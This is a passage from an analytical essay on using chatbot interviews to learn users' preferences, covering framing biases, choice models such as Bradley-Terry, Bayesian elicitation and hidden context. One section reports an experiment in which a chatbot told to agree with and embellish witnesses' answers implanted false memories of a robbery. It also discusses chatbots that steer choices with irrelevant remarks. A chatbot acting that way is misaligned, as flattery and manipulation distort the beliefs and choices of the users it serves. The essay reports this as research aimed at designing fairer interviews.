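The third choice, between a moderate and a risky investment, showed no status quo bias after either kind of conversation. An earlier study of 756 people by the same researchers, *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), found a significant bias only for the budget. The share of people choosing the 60/40 split rose from 10% to 39% after an easy task and from 17% to 54% after a demanding one. Both studies cite the same preregistration, so some participants may appear in both, and the two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

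Some of this preference for the existing option may not be bias. Moving to another college means selling a house and leaving friends, and someone may have had good reasons for the existing budget. But a user has less reason to respect the starting settings of a news feed, which a designer may have picked in a hurry. She is also likely to accept them even before she gets tired, so keeping the interview short won't prevent this.

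Wording may have a different effect. Pilli and Nallur (2026) report the status quo results again in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* and add a framing experiment with 548 people. They measured the difference in answers between two wordings using Cohen's h, where a change from 50% to 60% is about 0.2 and a change from 50% to 83% is about 0.73.

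| Choice | What the wording changed | After easy questions | After demanding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe or a risky plan | How the chatbot described the outcomes | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Two restaurants | Distance in miles or in minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Public transport or a car | Whether it mentioned sustainability | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Only the 0.73 and the 0.57 differ significantly from zero. Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation strengthens framing. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because their published confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of some 46 people. Their other 2026 paper gives intervals twice as wide for the same status quo data. By a rough calculation, the gap between 0.21 and 0.73 has a standard error of 0.3, which leaves it just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the gap for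 transport is well short of it. It would still be sensible to ask the most important questions before any that require arithmetic or a good memory.

### An interviewer that agrees

Chatbots often tell people what they seem to want to hear (sycophancy). *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how an agreeable chatbot affects an interview, although it studied memories, not preferences. Two hundred people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. One group went straight on to a memory test. The rest first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

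Some people answered questions on a form, and others answered a chatbot that only asked the questions in turn. A third group answered a chatbot instructed to agree with every answer and reinforce it. If someone said there had been a camera, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The table gives the share of the five false details that people then remembered.

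| Interview | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Moving the questions from a form to a chat made no significant difference, but having the chatbot agree with the answers added almost 10 points. This chatbot also repeated the false detail and added to it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm a simple "that's right" would have done.

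A user can misremember the experiences behind her wishes, though she can't be wrong about the wishes themselves in the way a witness can be wrong about a car. A preference interview also has no video to check her answers against. A good interviewer asks her to name a story she was glad to have read. If the chatbot replies that the story must have changed how she saw the courts, she may remember it that way from then on.

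Direct persuasion also seems to work. Pilli and Nallur describe experiments by Kalashnikova and colleagues in which chatbots and robots moved people's opinions on environmental questions more than human speakers did. People may also adjust their answers without pressure from the interviewer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it better behaviour. So even opening with an honest explanation of what the answers are for can change them. The chatbot should still give this explanation, since the alternative is to deceive the user, but it should use the same wording for everyone.

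### A check that found no shift

Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in their GATE experiment and didn't find any. For each test case, they plotted the share of chatbot users who said yes against the share of paragraph writers who did. The points lay around the line where the two shares are equal.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't push everyone hard in the same direction. If five minutes of questions had made people more willing to excuse the theft of bread, the points for most of the 28 bread cases would have moved to the same side of the line. A modest shift on a few cases would be much harder to see. Only about 25 people wrote paragraphs on each subject, so the share who say yes to any one case is uncertain by around 10 percentage points. The paragraph writers had also just spent several minutes thinking about their preferences, so if thinking about a subject is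 enough to change people's minds, both groups could have changed in the same way.

Averages can also hide large changes. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about foreign news, and 50 of them wanted more of it beforehand. The chatbot asks each person about whatever they mention first. One man mentions the cost of petrol and decides that he needs to follow the Middle East. A woman mentions that the news makes her gloomy and decides that she wants less news about wars. If 20 people switch in each direction, 50 still want more foreign news, and a plot like Li's would show no effect even though 40 people changed their answers. A chatbot that adapts its questions to each user seems especially likely to produce this pattern, because it doesn't push everyone in the same direction.

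Those 40 people wouldn't be proof that the chatbot had influenced anyone, though, because people often change their answers from one day to the next with no interview in between.

### Separating discovery from influence

A team can find out more with four groups and three rounds of judgements.

1. Everyone judges the same 20 headlines before any interview.
2. The team assigns people at random to an interview that leans towards foreign news, one that leans against it, a neutral one, or a few minutes on an unrelated task.
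3. Everyone judges headlines again, with some new ones mixed in.
4. A month later, everyone judges them once more, without seeing their earlier answers.

Two subtractions then give the main results:

effect of wording = share who want foreign news after the interview leaning towards it − share who want it after the interview leaning against it,

extra switching = share who change their answer around the neutral interview − share who change it with no interview.

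Here are some invented results for one headline.

| Group | Changed their answer | Wanted the story afterwards | Wanted it a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview leaning towards | 30% | 62% | 55% |
| Interview leaning against | 31% | 44% | 50% |
| Neutral interview | 22% | 53% | 53% |
| No interview | 12% | 52% | 52% |

Wording made a difference of 18 points on the day but only 5 a month later, so a record made on the day would mostly have captured a passing mood. After the neutral interview, 22% of people changed their answer, compared with 12% of those who had no interview. Comparing averages, roughly as Li and colleagues did, misses this 10-point difference and makes the interview look harmless, because 53% wanted the story after the neutral interview and 52% wanted it without any interview.

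The neutral interview may have helped those extra people discover a preference, or it may have led them to adopt one. It would be useful to know whether they keep the new answer for a month, but that wouldn't show which happened, since false memories in the robbery experiment lasted a week. As with the retired teacher, it would help to show them the case for the opposite answer. If someone has discovered that she cares about a war because her brother lives near it, hearing that foreign news is gloomy shouldn't change her mind.

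People in this design may repeat their first judgements to look consistent, which would hide some of the effect, so the team could have half of each group skip the first round. The same language model may also have written both leaning interviews and put the same bias into each, for instance by treating news as a duty, so a person should write or at least edit one of them. Afterwards, the team should tell everyone who had a leaning interview that it leaned, and offer them the chance to start again.

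It also takes a lot of people. If each person judges a single headline, a team needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, and about 90 for a difference between 50% and 70%. The team needs fewer people if each one judges several headlines. A company with a popular assistant could recruit enough users quickly, but a small research group might have to give up the neutral interview or test only for large effects.

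### What helps

People have to interpret even a neutrally worded question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer?" to avoid influencing participants, whose choices fitted regret much better than partial return. Participants seem to have taken the question to be about good driving. An interviewer who uses a neutral question should ask some users how they understood it.

A team can also write and test its main questions in advance, and let the model improvise only the follow-ups. Models seem able to keep to a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews three studies of AI voice interviewers, including one with a 123-question survey. None reported that the interviewer had invented a question or an answer option, or asked anything out of order, but the researchers may not have checked for these errors.

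Questions put to the predictor model need careful wording as well. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on law, medicine, finance and robotics, changing the question but not the facts. In one example, a model answers yes when asked whether someone's problem is a question about courts, and yes again when asked to confirm that it is not. If developers ask a predictor like that to confirm that the woman would enjoy a story, it may answer yes for almost any story. They can check for this by also asking it to confirm that she would not enjoy it.

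In an experiment on everyday decisions, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used balanced options, each with one benefit and one downside. For the news assistant, one option might be to see stories as they break, with more errors, and the other to see them a few hours later, with more of the facts. Balanced options should make it harder for users to guess which answer they are expected to give, but the experiment had no unbalanced options for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the balance helped.

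The order of the options is easier to deal with. In tests of what AI models prefer, *Utility Engineering* (2025) varies the order and pools the results. The same method works for people, but the order has to be varied while they are answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added a copy of every comparison to their training data with the two paths swapped, which stops an algorithm from learning that the first path tends to be preferred. But if someone chose a path because it came first, the swapped copy still records that path as the better one.

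A "no view" answer lets people avoid inventing a preference. The control group in the van experiment used "can't tell" 27 times, which suggests that some people will choose such an answer when it is offered. The researchers discarded those answers, which made sense for training their algorithm, but an assistant should keep them because they show where it ought to ask again or leave the decision to the user. Persistent follow-up can undo the benefit. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* describes interviewers that ask again when someone says "Liberal" and the options are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal". That produces usable data, but if the person meant only "Liberal", the added detail comes from the survey.

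Most designers also read a summary back to the user and invite corrections. Zheng and colleagues' main results cast doubt on this remedy. Their 180 participants used an assistant for decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, each with a list of firm requirements. Half got a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two thirds of the recommendations broke one of the requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week.

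People who had answered questions felt better understood. They spent less time checking the recommendation, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted it as it was, including its mistakes. They were particularly likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. The recommendations they received followed the preferences they had just given, so part of their confidence may have come from seeing this rather than from the questions themselves. A summary has the same advantage because it repeats what the user has just said, and it arrives when she feels most understood.

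So the summary should make it easy to disagree. The chatbot can put the user's own words next to each line and ask which line fits her least, which she can't answer with a polite yes. A team can also plant a mistake in some summaries, such as a dislike of sport that the user never mentioned, count how many people notice it, and then correct it. If half of them miss it, their approval of the other lines is weak evidence that those lines are accurate. The share who miss it may well be that high. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one recommendation that broke a requirement and another that contained a factual error. Six found the broken requirement, and only one found the error.

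### Help and steering

Some influence is welcome. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a tool for adjusting a text's style, points out that a writer may not know she wants a message to be less deferential until she sees a control for it. She might have struggled to ask for the change, but she can recognise that she wanted it. A chatbot that never raised anything new would leave her with whatever came to mind first, which might itself have been influenced by an advertisement she saw that morning.

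Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that he never wants a feeding tube, and the chatbot mentions that doctors sometimes use one for a few weeks while a patient recovers. If he had assumed the tube would be permanent and now changes his instructions, he has corrected a mistake. Now suppose another patient wants every treatment, and the chatbot remarks that most people don't like to be a burden on their families. That may also be true, but it gives him no information about the treatments, and it is most likely to change his answer if he feels ashamed and doesn't examine the remark.

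One test of a remark is whether it would still work if the user knew why the chatbot had made it. Information about temporary tubes would be just as useful to the patient if he learned that the chatbot mentions them because people often don't know about them. But he would be angry to learn that it mentions families because this makes people refuse expensive care. Another test is whether the chatbot treats the opposite answer the same way. If it tells people who refuse a tube about recovery, it should tell people who accept one about the discomfort and the risk of infection.

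A chatbot can pass both checks and still have a lot of influence, because it chooses which true things to mention and people can only think about a few at a time. Designers can't remove this influence, but if the record shows which considerations came from the chatbot, they can let users go through the decision again without those considerations.

Training people to fit a preference model is acceptable when a company pays them to apply its rule, as it might pay someone to grade essays. But if their answers are supposed to express their own values, the training steers them, even if it improves every measure of prediction. For example, a chatbot could teach the woman to judge stories only by topic. Its predictor would then get more of her choices right, but she might forget that she used to care who wrote the stories.

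## Turning answers into a model of the user's choices

Suppose the woman with the news assistant has compared pairs of headlines, and the assistant must now rank several thousand stories she has never seen. The traditional tool for this is a choice model, a formula that uses the estimated worth of the options to calculate the probability that she will choose each one. The usual formula is short, and anyone can check its assumptions against her answers. But it also produces a precise-looking number when her answers conflict, so it helps to know how that number is calculated.

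### From noisy judgements to a formula

Start from the idea that each story has a fixed worth to her, its utility, and that she judges it with some error each time. If u is the utility and ε the error, she picks story A over story B when

uA + εA > uB + εB.

How often that happens depends on the errors. Suppose they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)). To find the probability that she picks A, take every value x that her judgement of A could have, multiply its density by the probability that her judgement of B comes out lower, and add up the results:

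P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−(x − uA)) · exp(−exp(−(x − uA))) · exp(−exp(−(x − uB))) dx = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(uA) gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

The probability P depends only on the gap between the utilities. We can also calculate the gap from P, because the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

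In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had used normally distributed errors. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, distinguish the two models in theory by how impressions form. Errors are normal if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and often Gumbel, as in Bradley-Terry, if it is the strongest of them. In practice the two models usually fit almost equally well. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, uses the choices of 303 Viennese students between foreign universities. Thurstone's model places London 0.42 above Paris, which gives a student a 0.66 probability of preferring London. Bradley-Terry would need a gap of about 0.68 for the same probability, because its errors are more spread out. The choice of error can still affect how precisely one can estimate the utilities, as *Parameter Estimation for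 Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out.

If she picks one headline from a list, Gumbel errors give the logit model for several options:

P(A) = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB) + exp(uC) + …).

This doesn't yet help with tomorrow's stories, because each new story would need its own utility. The usual solution is to compute a story's utility from its attributes. Suppose her weights are 1.0 for courts, 0.3 for foreign news and −0.8 for gossip. A report on a judge's affair scores 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and one on trade talks abroad scores 0.3, so the predicted probability that she picks the affair is 1 / (1 + exp(0.1)), or about 0.48. The assistant can now make a prediction about any story whose attributes it can identify.

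### What the formula takes for granted

The model scores every option on a single scale. If it scores court reports above foreign news and foreign news above football, the gap between court reports and football must be larger than either of the other two gaps.

The model also treats the errors in the woman's answers as independent. If she has a headache during the interview, or every question leans the same way, her errors will all go in the same direction, and ten answers will tell us less than ten with independent errors would. Because the model doesn't account for this, its estimates will be more certain than they should be.

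The logit for several options also assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. Suppose the user is equally likely to choose a court report and a football report, and the assistant adds a second agency's version of the court report. The formula now gives each of the three reports a one-third chance, but she would probably still choose football about half the time and split the rest between the two court reports. This is a problem for a news assistant because news feeds are full of near-copies.

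Comparisons also have no zero point. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. The woman may prefer court reports to football and want neither at breakfast. Adding "I'd skip both" to the choices would help. If the chatbot asks her to compare topics in one session and writers in another, with no item in common, it can't put the results on one scale.

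Among the Viennese students, 67 had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, but only 19 had none between London and Stockholm. Statisticians can model such answers by assuming that a student says "no preference" whenever the judged gap between two universities is below a threshold. For these data, the threshold implies that a student who likes two universities equally will say "no preference" about 12% of the time. The threshold seems sensible for students who had thought about both places. But a student who knew nothing about either would give the same answer, and the model would record a near-tie when the student had no opinion.

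### Three kinds of story

Let A be court reports, B foreign news and C football. With fresh headlines each time, the woman chooses A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B over C in 6 of 10. The gaps are

uA − uB = ln(8/2) = 1.39,

uB − uC = ln(6/4) = 0.41.

Adding them puts A 1.79 above C, so the model predicts that she will choose A over C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.79)) = 0.86. Multiplying the odds is a quicker way to get the same result, since 4 to 1 times 1.5 to 1 is 6 to 1.

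Now suppose the assistant asks her to compare A with C ten times and she chooses A only 5 times. If 0.86 were exactly right, she would choose A 5 times or fewer less than 1% of the time. But 0.86 is an estimate from only twenty answers. Allowing for that uncertainty, the mismatch is about one and a half standard errors, which is not very surprising. With ten times as many answers in the same proportions, it would be nearly five standard errors, and something would have to be wrong with the model. She might compare court reports with foreign news by importance, but with football by how much she enjoys them. Or she may have answered the later questions on a Saturday, when her preferences were different.

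Fitting the model to all thirty answers does not reveal the problem. When each pair comes up equally often, the fitted utilities depend only on how many comparisons each option won. A won 13, C (football) won 9 and B (foreign news) won 8. The model therefore ranks football slightly above foreign news, although she preferred foreign news in six of their ten comparisons. It predicts a 0.67 probability that she chooses A over B, but she did so in 8 of 10 comparisons. For A over C it predicts 0.63, but she chose A in 5 of 10. An assistant that kept only the three utilities could not detect these mismatches, so whoever runs the system should compare the predictions with the answers pair by pair.

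### One pair, two wordings

Suppose instead that the chatbot asks about court reports and foreign news in two ways. Under the first wording she chooses A in 8 of 10, and under the second in 3 of 10. Pooling gives 11 of 20, or 0.55, and a gap of only 0.20. She looks nearly indifferent, but she leaned clearly one way under each wording. (With ten answers each, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about 7% of the time, so a careful team would collect more.)

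The usual remedy is a wording term, w, which raises the gap under one wording and lowers it under the other:

gap + w = ln(8/2) = 1.39,

gap − w = ln(3/7) = −0.85.

Half the sum gives a base gap of 0.27, and half the difference gives a wording effect of 1.12 in either direction. These two figures are a much better description than 0.55, because they show that the wording matters about four times as much as the topic.

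The 0.27 is the average of the two gaps. It measures her preference apart from the wording only if both wordings are equally far off, and other assumptions fit her answers just as well.

| Assumption | Base gap | Effect of first wording | Effect of second wording | Base chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wordings are equally far off | 0.27 | +1.12 | −1.12 | 0.57 |
| The first wording is the right one | 1.39 | 0 | −2.23 | 0.80 |
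| The second wording is the right one | −0.85 | +2.23 | 0 | 0.30 |

Every row predicts 8 of 10 and 3 of 10 exactly, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish between them. The average also depends on which wordings the team happened to write. Adding a third wording that gave 8 of 10 would raise the average from 0.27 to 0.64, even if nothing about the woman had changed.

The team needs evidence from outside the fit to choose between the rows. If one wording contained a false presupposition, the team has a reason to drop it. If the wordings are different questions, as the ones about partial return and regret were, both of her answers may be right, and their average is not an answer to either question. A more elaborate model of her errors would not help, because the problem is what her answers are evidence of.

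### Choosing the next question

The chatbot can also use its estimate of someone's utilities, and the uncertainty in that estimate, to pick its next question. It can compare possible questions by their expected information, the amount by which the answer should reduce that uncertainty on average.

Suppose the chatbot has two equally likely explanations for the woman's interest in courts. Either she wants to understand the law, or she enjoys the drama. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, so it starts with one bit. When one explanation has probability p, the uncertainty left is

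H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The chatbot could ask whether she would read a dry article about a planning ruling. If she wants to understand the law, she would say yes with probability 0.9; if she wants drama, with probability 0.1. Either answer raises the probability of one explanation to 0.9. Since H(0.9) is 0.47, the question provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. If the chatbot instead asked about a profile of a new judge, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4. H(0.6) is 0.97, so that question provides only 0.03 bits. It would take six answers like this, all favoring the same explanation, to reach the confidence that one answer to the planning question gives.

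A question can be unhelpful even when its answer is hard to predict. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. The answer is uncertain, but it has no bearing on films. In the paper's experiments, picking questions whose answers were hard to predict was no better for learning film preferences than telling a model to ask something informative.

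The calculation relies on the assumed probabilities, which is a weakness when the way a question is asked affects the answer. If the chatbot words the planning question so flatteringly ("Do you make time for serious legal reporting?") that 90% of people say yes whatever they are like, the answer gives no information about her. But if she says yes, a system that still assumes 0.9 and 0.1 will go from 50% to 90% confidence that she wants to understand the law. Worse, it will keep choosing questions like this, because it calculates that they are the most informative.

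### Bayesian interviews with language models

Simple fitting is unreliable in a short interview. If the woman chooses court reports every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Bayesian methods avoid this by starting with a range of plausible weights, called the prior, and giving more probability to those that fit her answers. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that combines this approach with a language model.

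GPT-4 first listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. OPEN then generated a large set of imaginary readers, or "personas", each with its own weight for each feature. The weights averaged zero, so the starting set didn't favor liking or disliking any feature, but they varied more for the features GPT-4 had ranked highly. Each question offered two options with two features apiece, which makes 990 possible questions. OPEN calculated how much information each question was expected to provide, and GPT-4 wrote out the most informative one with a made-up example article for each option. After each answer, OPEN generated a new set of personas, giving more influence to the earlier ones that would probably have answered the same way.

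About 40 people used each version for five minutes and then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The score was the gain in accuracy over the course of the interview, with extra credit for early gains. Handa and colleagues found that:

- OPEN's weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers.
- Choosing comparisons by expected information beat letting GPT-4 make them up.
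- When GPT-4 did the predicting, open questions beat both kinds of comparison by a wide margin, but OPEN with its own weights still did best overall.
- People did much worse when they saw the bare features and had to interpret the comparison themselves. One wrote, "I was thoroughly confused".

The language model was useful for finding features and writing questions, but the statistical model was better at predicting the user's choices from her answers. This result comes from GPT-4 on a single subject, and a current model might well close the gap. The fixed list of features is a more lasting limitation. If it omits who wrote an article, the weights can never show that she cares about authorship, however many questions she answers.

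Participants also ranked the ten features, and their rankings predicted their choices poorly. Handa and colleagues take this to mean that people's own rankings are not a good guide to their actual preferences. A ranking does leave out how far apart the features are, which is hard for anyone to judge. But someone may also rank science first because she wants to read more of it, and then pick the article on what to cook this week. The weights predict her choice better, but she might still stand by her ranking.

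Other researchers have changed one part or another of this design.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, plan several questions ahead instead of choosing the best single question each time. They also use Bradley-Terry with utilities that add up across criteria. An answer that conflicts with earlier ones makes some weights less probable without ruling them out, so one mistaken answer can't permanently exclude the right weights. Despite its title, the paper assumes that the person has a true preference model from the start and that the questions bring the estimate closer to it. The estimate would settle just as well if the questions were constructing the preference, so its settling doesn't confirm that assumption.

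Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, used an interview to set the prior for people looking for a flat. When the language model stated the weights itself, the final system ordered 48.8% of pairs of Madrid flats correctly, no better than chance. When the model only ranked the features and the software drew a range of weights from the ranking, the figure was 61.3%. Even 25 comparisons did not correct the overconfident prior that the stated weights produced. A hand-written prior, the same for every user, reached 60.5%, so the interview added almost no measurable benefit. The study also simulated its users, with only four types, and the hand-written prior probably suited most of them.

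Choudhury and colleagues use paragraphs describing a person's taste as hypotheses, instead of weights. A language model estimates how someone with each taste would answer, and the system discards any paragraph that conflicts with earlier answers. When GPT-4o had to identify an animal in 20 Questions, the full system succeeded 93% of the time. Without the check for conflicts, it succeeded only 25% of the time, because the model kept proposing animals that earlier answers had ruled out. When the model was simply told to ask good questions, it succeeded 45% of the time. In a test with 200 simulated film fans, the full system's recommendations also got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but by a smaller margin.

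*Value of Information* (2026) leaves more to the language model, which gives a probability for each candidate explanation of what the user wants, then gives new ones after each imagined answer. This avoids the need for an updating formula but relies on the model to update sensibly. When Choudhury and colleagues tried a version that relied on the model's updates in a similar way, success in the animal game fell from 93% to 70%. A fixed list of candidates may make updating easier.

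The user has to wait for all this calculation. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained a model in advance to ask questions with high expected information, at less than a twenty-fifth of the running cost of Choudhury's method. They tested it on 20 Questions and medical diagnosis, which have right answers. Nobody knows yet whether the training carries over to questions about preferences, where there may be no right answer.

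### Rules that no set of weights can follow

Some people choose by a clear rule that the model can't represent. Suppose three reports cover the same event. Report A comes out at once and gets 60% of the details right, B comes out an hour later and gets 70%, and C comes out an hour after that and gets 80%. A user takes the earlier report unless the later one is at least 15 percentage points more accurate. She chooses A over B and B over C, because each gain is only 10 points, but she chooses C over A, because that gain is 20. Her choices form a cycle, although each is easy to defend.

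Bradley-Terry can tolerate an occasional circle as an accident, but it requires circles to be equally likely in both directions. Hamilton and colleagues write the condition as

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A).

If she follows her rule 90% of the time, the left side is 0.729 and the right side is 0.001. The model can still be fitted, but because each report wins about as often as the others, all three get the same utility. The fitted model therefore represents her as indifferent, even though she hardly ever hesitates. Someone with exactly the opposite rule would get the same result.

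Other rules depend on combinations of features. Earlier, the woman settled on avoiding gossip except where it bears on public office. A weighted sum gives gossip a single weight. If that weight is negative, it counts against the minister's affair as well as the film star's, and if it is zero, gossip about film stars is no longer penalized. A designer who thinks of this can add a feature for gossip about people in office. But ten features make 45 possible pairs, far too many to estimate in five minutes, so the designer needs a way to choose which pairs to try, and the woman's own explanation is the obvious place to look.

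People may also switch rules. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people weighed the patients' characteristics differently from one day to the next. A single set of weights fitted to all of such a person's sessions would be an average and may not match how they decided on any of those days.

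### Hidden context

A change of rule, wording or person affects the answers but often isn't recorded in the data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such unrecorded influences hidden context, and they prove what pooled comparisons estimate when it is present.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five. A comparison records which option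 a user prefers but not how much is at stake, so users with the most at stake get no extra weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, given plenty of data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each rival they outrank. The resulting ranking doesn't always match the majority's preference.

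The same thing can happen with one person. Suppose nobody records the day on which the woman gives each answer. On workday mornings, when she gives 60% of her answers, she prefers short updates to long analysis and long analysis to celebrity profiles. On weekends, when she gives the other 40%, she prefers analysis to profiles and profiles to updates.

| Option | Beats updates | Beats analysis | Beats profiles | Borda count |
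|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short updates | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long analysis | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Celebrity profiles | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Updates beat each of the other options in most comparisons, but the model ranks analysis first because analysis does so well against celebrity profiles. Without the celebrity option, updates would have ranked first. A designer can therefore change which option ranks first by including one that nobody wants. In this case, the assistant will give the user long analysis at seven on a Tuesday morning, though she never asked for it.

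Pooling is harmless if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently, because the model still ranks the options by average utility. A passing mood that randomly makes her a little more or less keen on each story would fit this condition, but a weekend that turns her against short updates in particular would not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons alone, so a better algorithm won't remove the need to record the context.

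It may at least be possible to detect that context is missing. Researchers trained models to estimate a spread of utilities for each option instead of a single number, and calculated how much of the variation in utility came from the options themselves rather than from something hidden. They used a public dataset in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements and only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels. The low combined figure was a sign that the judgements followed more than one standard.

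A wide spread doesn't show what is missing, though. Someone who sees a wide spread for long analysis would have to guess that the day of the week matters, and can test that guess only if the system kept the date. The system should therefore log everything easy to record that might affect an answer, including the exact wording, the order of the options, the time, and what the chatbot had said just before.

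### Predicting straight from the transcript

The alternative is to give a language model the whole conversation along with a new story, instead of using the formula. Li and colleagues did this in their GATE experiment. Montazeralghaem and colleagues also keep a user's answers as text, without converting them to utilities.

The main advantage of using a language model is that the user's answers don't have to fit a list of features. If the woman says she avoids politics but likes to know what the council is doing to her street, the model can use that remark directly. It can also apply her rule about gossip and public office without a special feature for it. It can use her reasons too, which a weight leaves out. For example, a law student and someone waiting for a trial may both have a weight of 1.0 on courts, but for different reasons.

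With a transcript, the team loses the ability to inspect how the predictions are made. With fitted weights, it can see that courts have a weight of 1.0 and gossip −0.8. It can also add a term for wording, or remove a suspect answer, refit the weights and see what changed for every story. With a transcript, it can delete an answer and run the model again, but it learns the effect only on the stories it tries. It can ask the model for its reasons, but even a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the prediction.

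| | Fitted weights | Language model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "Politics, but only local" | Lost unless a feature covers it | Available in her own words |
| Effect of the chatbot's wording | Measurable if the wording varied and somebody logged it | Mixed in with everything else |
| Consistency with earlier answers | Visible by checking each pair | Uncertain, since models can overlook earlier answers |
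| Gaps in what she said | Stay uncertain until she answers | Easily filled with what such people usually like |
| Confidence | Follows from the model's assumptions | Has to come from the language model's own estimate |

Topics the interview didn't cover need particular care. If a woman mentions courts and foreign affairs, a language model may infer that she would dislike football, although nobody asked her. She may even agree with that prediction when she sees the resulting feed. Li and colleagues themselves suggest adding explicit measures of uncertainty to this kind of interview.

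Fitted weights are also less transparent than they look. In OPEN, a language model still chooses which features to list and determines whether an article has them, such as whether an article about a court ruling on vaccines counts as science. Eichelbeck and colleagues compress twelve features of a flat into six numbers before fitting. This improves accuracy, but the six numbers no longer represent anything as recognisable as rent or floor space.

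*HyperTrace* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system keeps five short, weighted descriptions of what a user might want, such as concise technical detail or more cautious wording. When new evidence arrives, a language model revises the descriptions, and the system gives more weight to those that fit. The system also introduces different ideas now and then to avoid settling on one explanation too soon. A user could read the five descriptions and object to one, which is hard to do with a page of numbers or a long transcript, but each description is still the model's interpretation.

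A team with the resources could run a simple fitted model next to the transcript predictor and look at where they disagree. The fitted model's weights give the story about the judge's affair a score of 0.2, so it might make the feed. The transcript predictor might leave it out because the user said she dislikes gossip. Neither model can settle the matter, because the chatbot never asked her whether a judge's private life bears on public office, which would be a good question for the next day.

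## Testing whether answers stay the same

Suppose the assistant asks the woman whether a judge's private life is relevant to public office, and she says no. A week later it asks again, and she says yes. She may have read something that changed her mind, misunderstood the question the first time, or had no view on either day. Most teams ask only once, so they would miss the change. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported how often people gave the same answer twice.

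### Four checks

The most direct check is to repeat a question later without showing the earlier answer. A person's test-retest consistency is the share of repeated questions that they answer the same way. With two options, someone who answers at random will match about half the time and has a one in eight chance of matching on all three of three repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other questions in between and preferably on another day. Someone answering at random would have only about a 2% chance of matching on 12 or more of 15 repeats. Researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait. People may still remember their answers after an hour, but if the wait is six months, they may have good reason to answer differently.

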